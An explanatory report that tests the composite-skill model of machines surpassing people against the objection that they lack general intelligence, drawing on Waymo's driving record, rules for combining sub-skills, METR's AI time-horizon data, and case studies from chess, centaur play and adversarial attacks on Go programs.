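# Do machines win by mastering enough skills? The composite-skill model and the objection that they lack general intelligence

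## The claim and the terms it uses

The composite-skill model is a view about how machines overtake people. Driving a car, playing chess and doing a job each draw on several abilities, and people judge the result as a whole. On this view the result is a function of those abilities, so a machine can win while still worse than a person at some of them, as long as its abilities together outweigh the person's.

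A common objection is that machines lack general intelligence. On this view, engineers can build one skill after another into a machine, but it cannot pick up a skill that nobody gave it, and many activities eventually require one. A person can consistently accept both the composite-skill model and this objection, because the model describes how machines take over an activity and the objection gives a reason they don't take over others. For example, someone could believe that machines won at chess because a short list of skills was enough, and that they will not take over teaching a class of six-year-olds because nobody could list the skills it requires.

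### An example: driving

Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* uses driving to illustrate the model. He thought self-driving cars were already much better than people at split-second reflexes, "estimating differences" (presumably a slip for distances) and not getting lost, but much worse at adapting to weird conditions, such as ice on the road or an animal running onto it.

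Distance is the simplest case. A self-driving car can measure the gap to the vehicle in front with laser and radar sensors, while a person has to judge it by eye. Machines can also react faster. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) reports a simulator study in which drivers took 0.7 seconds on average to recognise an obstacle and begin to steer. The collision-avoidance system in *REACT* (2025) responded in about 35 to 50 milliseconds on average, which is 14 to 20 times faster. That ratio somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because the human time includes everything up to the first movement of the steering wheel, while the machine's covers only the software.

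A collision in Santa Monica, California, illustrates how much a fraction of a second can matter. On 23 January 2026 a nine-year-old girl crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles near a school, into the path of a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, whereas the company's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so the lower speed means less than a fifth of the energy. The preliminary report from the US accident investigator, the NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), includes the 17 mph, the braking and the girl's minor injuries, but neither of the other two speeds,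 so the comparison with a human driver relies on Waymo's own figures.

The odd situations look very different. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, it did so because three robotaxis had entered an active construction closure on one freeway and a robotaxi on another had moved to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. In May Waymo had paused service in two states because its cars were driving into flooded streets, and on another occasion its robotaxis had shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. Days after the ban, Waymo issued two recalls, one of them over officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic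 control* reports that this recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Mack Hogan describes encountering a police "traffic break" soon after he moved to California. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on zigzags slowly across every lane so that nobody can overtake. Hogan had never heard of the practice and was confused, but he reasoned that an officer driving this way probably didn't want to be passed, so he slowed down and stayed behind. People who raise the objection think a machine cannot work out what to do in a situation it was never taught to handle, as Hogan did.

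The machine still does well overall on at least one measure. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. These are the company's own figures, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways, where the November trouble happened.

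### Terms

An *activity* is something people do that they judge as a whole, such as playing chess, driving or doing a job. A *sub-skill* is an ability that an activity draws on and that can be measured separately. Reaction time is a clear example. In its safety tests, Waymo compares its cars with a simulated attentive driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that this driver's response time comes from a statistical fit to real drivers who had their eyes on the road. In the fit, response time increases linearly with the time the surprising event takes to unfold, so drivers respond faster to an abrupt event than to a gradual one. Engineers can shift the line up or down to make the simulated driver slower or faster, much as if they had picked a different percentile of the human population, without changing anything else about the driver.

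"Coping with odd situations" fits the definition badly. An engineer can test a car on construction zones, floods, and an officer's hand signals, but the list has no natural end, and good scores on the first two may not predict the third. The phrase may be better understood as a label for many small sub-skills, most of which nobody has named.

Builders can give a machine a skill in two ways. One is to write out the rules, as IBM's programmers did for much of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The other is *training*. The builders start with a program that contains many adjustable values, run examples through it, and use a procedure that gradually changes the values until the outputs are close to what they want. In *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that needs no example answers, the program produces actions, a scoring rule rewards the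 results, and the procedure makes the rewarded actions more likely. A program can learn chess this way by playing against itself, with a win as the reward.

A *language model* is a program that has learned, from a vast amount of text, to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. After the initial training, developers refine a model, for instance for specific tasks, in a stage called post-training. The second International AI Safety Report attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training, according to the key findings quoted in barnoldlaw's *AI Safety* (2026).

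A *supplied skill* is one that a machine's builders programmed in or trained it on directly. Deep Blue had few. A language model's supplied skills are hard to list, because its training text contains some instruction in almost everything. People who argue about whether such a model has learned something "by itself" are often arguing about which skills count as supplied. A *narrow system* is a machine that performs well only in the activity its builders made or trained it for. Deep Blue is the standard example, and a driverless car is another.

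A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how good a machine is and to compare machines with one another and with people. The word can also mean a human reference figure, as in Waymo's crash statistics.

The meaning of *general intelligence* has long been disputed, and the term has at least two senses. In the breadth sense, it means being good at many different activities. In the acquisition sense, it means being able to learn new skills efficiently, whatever skills one already has. A newborn child has almost no general intelligence in the first sense but an enormous amount in the second. The objection to the composite-skill model depends on the acquisition sense, because it concerns skills that the builders did not supply. It is called the *missing-general-intelligence objection* in the rest of this report.

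### Earlier statements of the idea

Neither view has a clear founder. Wheeler (2008) points out in *God's Machines* that both appear in René Descartes's *Discourse on the Method*, published in 1637, more than 300 years before the first work on artificial intelligence. Descartes was looking for tests that would tell a machine from a human being. In the passage reprinted in *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge*, he grants that machines might do many things as well as people or better, but he thinks they would fail at others and so show that they were machines. Reason is "an universal instrument", useful on every occasion, while a machine's organs each need a particular arrangement for each particular action. He thought it practically impossible for a machine to have enough different organs to deal with everything that comes up in life.

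Descartes's argument is close to the modern objection, with "organ" in place of "supplied skill". It is also an argument about quantity. He objected that there were too many actions for a machine's organs to cover, not that any single action was beyond them. Someone with more faith in engineering could reply that builders can work through the actions, even if there are many.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that the unevenness has a pattern. Computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers comparatively easily, but it is very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The blog Second Thoughts quotes this "Moravec's paradox" in a discussion of chess, which rewards both good judgement and the exploration of thousands of lines of play. People are strong only at the first. On this account, computers win at chess because the game is orderly enough for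 calculation to work well.

In May 1997, days after Deep Blue's victory, the economist Robin Hanson posted *Is Software Generality Overrated?* (1997) to an internet mailing list. He wrote that a machine had again passed a long-foreseen milestone, and that it was again a focused, non-general system that owed more to standard software engineering than to any attempt at a general reasoner. Hanson had no doubt that software as broad as a human mind would be possible one day, but he asked how long the costs of generality, relative to its benefits, would delay it. In a postscript, he asked whether anyone had a source for a British panel of the early 1970s that had come to a similar conclusion. He remembered the name as "lightfoot", but very probably meant the Lighthill report of 1973.

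Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, went further in 2014 in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He observed that people in the field had thought in terms of general intelligence since the field began, but that AI had succeeded without it at chess, at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and in cars that could navigate cluttered roads but do little else. He argued that anyone who had estimated the feasibility of general intelligence in 1956 should have lowered that estimate since. He suspected that high performance across many domains might be very hard to build and that a generalist might compete poorly with a specialist, which he illustrated with a small numerical example. He remained convinced that general intelligence was possible. His post uses the term in the breadth sense. The acquisition sense came up in the comments, where one reader suggested that the nearest real thing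 to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module", which is not very clever itself but produces specialised modules on demand.

Alexander's 2017 post gives the most explicit early version of the composite-skill model, though he offered it only as one theory among several. He wanted to explain why computers had spent decades between the level of a mediocre human player and that of the best. He suggested that perhaps they had never been at a human level in any general way, but were superhuman at some sub-abilities and subhuman at others, with an average that fell within normal human variation. His second example was chess, where people were still better at parts of the game long after Deep Blue's win. In an older chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis distinguished between tactics, where game-playing programs were enormously superior, and strategy, where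 people were sometimes still better. Alexander was not satisfied with his own theory because he found it odd that such uneven abilities should so often average out within the human range.

The current phrase for the unevenness is "jagged intelligence". The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) says the people who build AI widely use it for systems that are far better than humans at some tasks and far worse at others. The safety report that barnoldlaw quotes uses the same word for models that reach gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but fail at some seemingly simple tasks. Jaggedness usually refers to unevenness across whole tasks, such as writing good proofs but bad jokes, which alone has no bearing on who wins at chess. Alexander was talking about the ingredients of a single task.

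### The premises

The composite-skill model comes down to three premises, and the objection is a fourth claim alongside them.

1. **Activities decompose into sub-skills.** There is practical support for this from education. The designers of computer tutoring systems, as the psychologist Art Graesser explains, identify the "knowledge components" of a subject such as algebra or physics and draw up a table, a Q-matrix, of which components each problem requires. School subjects are a favourable case, however, since somebody has already arranged them for teaching. Nobody has done the same for everything that can happen on a road.

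2. **Machines can surpass people at sub-skills, one by one.** Scientific American's *Why a machine defeating a human does not signal the apocalypse* has a strong version: special-purpose hardware or programming will outpace general human intellect whenever someone can state the goal of a subproblem clearly and precisely. The article compares this with a hand axe, which digs up roots better than a hand does and is useless for holding a spear. The condition about a clear goal carries much of the weight. "Brake as soon as something enters the lane" meets it, and "behave sensibly around a police car that is doing something strange" does not.

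3. **Enough of these sub-skills decide the whole activity.** Different abilities improve at different rates, so a machine that has only just reached human level on every skill a task requires will probably be far above it on some, as *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* argues. The third premise is bolder, because it allows the machine to win earlier, with some skills still below human level. How much earlier depends on what "enough" means, and that can differ from one activity to the next. Dominic Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, notes that accident figures for self-driving cars benefit both from a higher ceiling, in the form of superhuman signal processing, and from a higher floor, meaning fewer mistakes that no human would make.

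4. **Machines cannot acquire skills that nobody supplied, because they lack general intelligence.** Someone who believes this can accept the first two premises as they stand. The quarrel is with the third, in activities where one of the deciding sub-skills is something the builders did not think of. The claim also has two parts, a statement about what machines cannot do and a diagnosis of why, and the statement could be true even if the diagnosis is wrong. Waymo's record is weaker evidence for it than it looks. US regulators are asking whether a software update of late 2025 failed to stop the company's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after it. In that case Waymo had tried to supply the skill, and the attempt seems to have gone badly, which is a different failure from never having had the skill at all.

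## How many skills are enough

On the third premise, a machine wins once enough of its sub-skills outweigh a person's. "Enough" is undefined without a *combination rule*, the function that turns levels of sub-skill into overall performance. Depending on the rule, a car that has superhuman reflexes but can't handle a road closure might be a better driver than a person, a worse one, or not a driver at all.

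### Three combination rules

Suppose an activity draws on n sub-skills with scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, and let P be the overall performance.

- Under a *compensatory rule*, strength in one sub-skill makes up for weakness in another. The usual form is a weighted average, P = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, with weights that add up to 1. A school that averages a pupil's marks uses a rule like this.
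- Under a *multiplicative rule*, P = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ. One low score pulls down the whole, and a single zero makes the result zero.
- Under a *weakest-link rule*, P = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Performance equals the lowest score, however good the others are.

Suppose a person scores 0.95 on each of ten sub-skills, and a machine scores 0.999 on nine of them. The table shows the score, x, that the machine needs on the tenth to win.

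| Combination rule | Person's result | Machine's result | x must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.95 | 0.899 + x/10 | 0.51 |
| Multiplication | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 | 0.999⁹ × x = 0.991x | 0.60 |
| Weakest link | 0.95 | x | 0.95 |

A machine that scores 0.55 on the tenth skill beats the person if overall performance is the average of the skill scores, but loses if it is their product. At 0.9, which most people would call competent, the machine still loses if overall performance equals the lowest skill score.

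The same numbers show how many skills the machine needs. Suppose it scores 0.999 on every skill it has mastered and 0.9 on the rest. Mastering six of the ten skills is then enough under averaging or multiplication, but the weakest-link rule requires all ten. If the machine scores 0.8 on the rest, averaging and multiplication both require eight, and at 0.5 all three rules require ten. So the number depends on how bad the machine is at the skills it hasn't mastered, and for moderate weaknesses that matters more than the choice between averaging and multiplying.

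The choice of combining rule matters a great deal when the machine lacks a skill altogether. Under an equal-weight average, a missing skill lowers the machine's score only by that skill's share. With 21 sub-skills instead of ten, a machine that scores 0.999 on twenty of them beats the person even with a zero on the last. Under multiplication, the score it needs on the last skill also falls as the list gets longer, to about 0.37 with twenty skills and 0.08 with fifty, because the person's small errors pile up. But the required score never reaches zero, so a machine that lacks a skill entirely always loses. The missing-general-intelligence objection therefore holds only under something like a multiplicative or weakest-link rule, or an average that gives the missing skill a heavy weight. If the tenth skill carries half the weight in the original example, the machine needs to score 0.90 on it.

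The rule for combining skills sometimes depends on who is judging. Waymo's crash statistics work like an average in which every mile counts the same, so quick braking on millions of ordinary miles can outweigh trouble at the occasional construction zone. California's regulator came closer to a weakest-link rule when it barred the same cars from freeways over a few incidents. In a game, the opponent also has some influence, because they can steer play towards whatever the machine does worst.

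### Mistakes that multiply

The multiplicative rule can be read in terms of probability. If each score is the chance of getting one part right, and the whole succeeds only when every part does, then the chance of overall success is the product of the scores. This assumes that errors are independent, so an error in one part doesn't change the chance of an error in another.

It is doubtful that people's mistakes on different skills are independent. Someone who is tired or drunk reacts late, misjudges distances and overlooks signs on the same evening. If a person's mistakes on the ten skills always coincided, that person would succeed on 95% of attempts, not 60%, and the machine would need at least 0.95 on its tenth skill. The weakest-link rule would then replace multiplication. If human errors cluster, the threshold of 0.60 is too low.

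In economics the multiplicative form goes back to the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. His production function describes a firm whose product goes through n tasks:

expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

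Here k is the firm's capital, α governs how much extra capital adds, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. Kremer defines q, a worker's skill, as the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker's task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always reduces its value by 5%. Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent. He also assumes that quantity can't substitute for quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

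In Kremer's function, an improvement in one task adds more to the result when the other tasks go well. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled workers end up in the same firms. The ten-skill example has the same property. Improving the machine's tenth skill by 0.01 raises its overall result by 0.0099, while the same improvement in one of the person's skills adds only 0.0063. Builders who have nearly perfected nine skills therefore have a strong incentive to work on the tenth. Economists have also applied O-ring reasoning to jobs in which machines do some of the tasks.

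### When is a specialist worth building?

Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* also uses multiplication in its numerical example, but adds the cost of building the machine. He scores a machine from 0 to 100 on each of three types of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific) and sets its power equal to the product of the scores. He chose the product in response to a comment that a being with a very low score on one scale would lose to a more general one.

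Armstrong then supposes that three designs take equal effort to build: (10,10,10), (20,20,5) and (100,5,5). Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist is the best choice even under a rule that punishes weakness. This is because his scale allows scores far above the generalist's. A driver who already scores 0.95 out of 1 can gain only about 5% by reaching 1, whereas Armstrong's specialist has ten times the generalist's score on one dimension and half of it on the other two. Under the weakest-link rule, the generalist wins with 10 against 5 for each of the others.

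The equal costs are an assumption, which Armstrong defends as possible rather than likely. They could arise, for instance, if high social intelligence were fairly easy to build but depended on a delicate balance that any gain in spatial intelligence would upset.

He also assumes that builders cannot easily network specialists together. In his example, combining (100,5,5) with (5,100,5) yields only (21,21,5), which has a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone. If the combined machine kept the best of both, it would be (100,100,5), with a power of 50,000, and building specialists would be a good way to get a generalist. So the example supports specialists over generalists only if joining specialists is hard. A comment under the post illustrates the difficulty with Columbus, who had to decide how much time to spend charming royalty, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. Narrow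 programs could advise on each task, but something would still have to weigh the tasks against one another. If that weighing is a further sub-skill, a machine could have all the others and still fail to combine them.

### A test on AI tasks

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has collected data that bear on the multiplicative rule. It tests AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them work through a task in many steps. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to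 task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

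In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a very simple explanation of the curve, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured by the time a human would take. The chances of getting through each minute multiply, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes only a quarter of two-day tasks. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). Setting this to 0.8 gives t/T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

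He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But subtasks are steps, not skills, and a hundred-step task may use the same three skills throughout. The data therefore test whether success rates multiply across steps, and they are evidence about sub-skills only to the extent that different steps need different ones.

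Later models departed further from the prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for the model, a ratio of about 0.09. At a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, sets how the failure rate changes during a task. At k = 1 the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for people. If k is 0.6, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.15 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.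 Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to the human one, because that would have explained the wide gap between its 50% and 80% lengths. He was puzzled that its estimate was much like those for other models.

### Do missing skills explain the gap?

One possible explanation is that some tasks need a skill the agent doesn't have. When skills are multiplied, a zero for one skill means the agent always fails those tasks, however short they are. This lowers the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon, since an agent that can never do a sixth of the tasks can fail very few of the others and still reach 80%. If the agent fails a fixed share of tasks at every length for this reason and has a constant failure rate on the others, a share of 16% is enough to lower the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.32 to 0.09.

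That result is striking for such a small share, but it also implies that the agent fails 16% of the shortest tasks. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes failures on tasks that should be very easy as occasional. If missing skills explain the gap, they must matter more in long tasks than in short ones. This seems plausible, since a long task is more likely to require an unusual skill.

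The larger problem is that METR infers the 80% horizon from a fitted logistic curve rather than observing it directly. On that curve, the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon times (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the steepness of the curve. The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on the slope, which a few odd results can change. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks and the agent manages 90%, the fit flattens the whole curve to account for the failures. The flatter curve overstates the 50% horizon and understates the 80% horizon.

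METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the current, larger set of tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, so the ratio is roughly 0.10. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. The ratio more than doubled, although the model's results on long tasks had not changed. An error in METR's procedure, which it corrected in March 2026, had also made all the curves a little too flat.

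METR tested several other curves on tasks left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted the results best, and it gives a ratio of about 0.19. Because the models share a slope, they all have the same ratio, so the odd gap for Opus 4.5 disappears. The ratio is still below 0.32, but some of the shortfall probably comes from noise in the human times, which METR thinks lowers 80% horizons.

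The 50% figure for Opus 4.5 is also uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could move the horizon significantly. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says it has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If the 80% figure stayed at 27 minutes, the ratio would be 0.13 or 0.07, respectively. Newer models don't help much. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

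Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all two-hour tasks carried the same risk, an agent that succeeded half the time would have mixed results on nearly all of them, because six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI models. The attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

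So tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Jonas Moss estimated how much this matters in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. For what appears to be Opus 4.5, his model gives an 80% horizon of around 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's figure by then was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his similar model had produced 80% horizons about twice METR's, and suggested that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. The size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction fits the missing-skill explanation.

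It also fits other explanations. An agent may fail a task every time because the task is broken, or because people find it easy for its length. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, which would be very odd if each minute of human work carried the same risk of failure. In visual computer use, 50% horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, which METR attributes to problems such as poor perception in its note on the limits of the measure. A simple average of sub-skills would not easily produce so large a drop from one weak sub-skill, unless perception had an enormous weight.

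All of this is compatible with multiplication within a single task. As Ord noted in 2025, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate seem to decline even if it is constant within each task, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever METR's curve has a ratio of 1/4 or less, some mixture of constant rates reproduces it exactly. Opus 4.5's ratio is 0.09, which is evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks. Because a mixture of constant rates would also produce that ratio, it can't show whether the rate changes during a task.

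Zhao goes further by using repeated attempts. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. For all five of the leading models in METR's older data, success at the two-hour task was less likely than that. In the newer data, the same was true for three of the five models that allowed the comparison, and the effect disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with times from actual human attempts. The result also depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants carried out much of the derivation.

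If the finding holds up, a second hour of work is harder for an agent than repeating the first. This might be because errors compound, or because the second hour requires skills that the first did not. Zhao proposes telling such explanations apart by cutting the same task off at several lengths and running an agent repeatedly on each version.

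## Chess, Go and driving as tests of the model

METR's data show how often an agent fails, but rarely which skill it lacked. Chess, Go and driving are easier to break down into skills because people have spent years studying what machines do well and badly at each.

### Chess

A chess player needs search, which means working through moves and replies to see where they lead, and positional judgement, which means seeing who stands better without working it out. According to a commenter on Slate Star Codex, the oldest programs added up standard values for the pieces and searched ahead on the assumption that both sides would pick their best moves. Programmers later added stored openings, precalculated endgames and more efficient search methods, while hardware got faster.

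The same commenter thinks chess programs improved so smoothly because deep search can largely replace positional understanding, which makes the rule for chess roughly compensatory. A grandmaster may judge from the position that a pawn will be lost, and a program can find the same loss by searching far enough ahead.

Garry Kasparov, quoted in The New Atlantis, recalled that the chess engines of the early 1990s were already dangerous opponents, but that their chess was "ugly and inhuman" and not much use for training. In 1997 he lost a six-game match to Deep Blue. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that this didn't make Deep Blue the stronger player overall. The paper, from AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, uses Elo ratings instead, in which the gap between two players predicts how they will score against each other. A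 beginner has about 800 points and a professional about 2200. The best program's rating passed the best human's only in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and Kasparov had 2851. That gap of 51 points predicts a score of about 57% for Rybka. The date is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, and people mostly against other people.

People could still beat strong programs in those years with "anti-computer" play, which meant steering the game towards whatever the program did badly. A good way to do this was to aim for positions where plans took so many moves that their results lay beyond the program's horizon, the depth at which it stopped searching.

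*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives examples from games played at a distance, where players have almost unlimited time and may use engines. Jon Edwards had just won the 32nd world championship in this form of chess. In an earlier game, he reached a position for which a 2014 opening book recommended castling. Engines of the time also recommended it because it keeps White a pawn ahead, but Black can then set up a blockade and draw the endgame. Edwards instead moved a rook and reached a different endgame, which was winning but too far ahead for the engines to calculate. He won on move 77.

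### Human-machine teams

In *freestyle chess*, players may use any computer help, and a person who plays with engines is called a centaur. For some years centaurs did better than engines playing alone, even though the engines would have easily beaten the same people playing unaided.

The composite-skill model predicts this. Suppose a team can use whichever partner is better at each sub-skill, but working together lowers its score by c through lost time and human slips. Suppose also that the person is better than the engine at only one sub-skill, which has weight w in the average, and that the person scores h on it and the engine scores m. The team then beats the engine if w(h − m) is greater than c. The person's weakness at everything else doesn't matter, because the engine does the rest. The team loses its advantage when w(h − m) falls to c, which can happen while the person is still slightly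 better at that sub-skill.

*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports how centaurs did against engines running alone in a 30-player tournament that Nickel directed, with a prize fund of $20,000. After 18 of the 29 rounds, the centaurs had won 24 of their 96 games against engines, lost 13 and drawn 59, a score of 53.5 to 42.5. That is a lead of about 40 Elo points, but it isn't strong evidence, because two equally good sides would split 37 decisive games at least that unevenly about one time in ten. The centaurs also had White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. If I weight their results with the two colours equally, their score falls from 56% to 54%.

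According to Nickel, the people chose the opening, decided how long to think, compared programs that disagreed, and exploited the opposing engine's known weaknesses. Few of their contributions were chess moves. In one position from the ninth round, Black had a winning queen check, but the engines rated the position as a draw. When Nickel tested it afterwards, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to show the check. Stockfish, another engine, needed three minutes, but it found the key idea in about half a minute if someone first entered the next few obvious moves by hand. A person who knew which moves to explore could therefore save the engine a lot of work. In the game, the centaur playing Black trusted the engines, missed the check and drew.

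The centaurs' advantage already depended on the opponent. A private engine that two participants ran on very powerful hardware scored exactly even against centaurs over 30 games.

An analysis of older games is similarly mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 team performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by engines alone, using a later engine to evaluate the moves. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they played the later engine's top choice, but slightly less than half of the top places when ranked by the average size of their errors.

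It is hard to say when the advantage ended. Edwards could still out-research his opponents in 2017, but he writes that engines based on neural networks changed everything in roughly the two years before 2023. He won his world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a win, which shows that one centaur can hardly beat another, but not that a centaur can't beat an engine. An answer to the LessWrong question *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* maintains that they do, for instance by finding mistakes in opening books and steering opponents into them.

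According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human partner's main job was to decide which engine to follow when engines disagreed. Engines then became so strong that this stopped making sense. Choosing between them is useful again because today's engines work on quite different principles, but a program now makes the choice. The human advantage therefore probably ended sometime between 2014 and the early 2020s.

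### Go

Go was much harder for the methods that worked in chess. It has far more possible moves at each turn, so a program cannot search as deeply, and search cannot easily replace judgement. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, according to Slate Star Codex. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game.

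AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, had the judgement that earlier Go programs lacked. It used one neural network to estimate who was winning and another to pick moves worth considering, and combined them with search. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world.

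Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and giving it access to KataGo's evaluation of any position. This took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is well above the level of the best human players. That setting allowed KataGo 4,096 "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it.

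It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo misjudges whether such a ring is in danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

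KataGo's developer had begun training it on such positions in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which gradually combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

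| Defence | Defender's visits | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

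Each row of the table is for a different adversary, and some adversaries' win rates depend heavily on how much the defender searches. One won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The adversary with the 91% win rate used a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. All the other adversaries in the table used rings.

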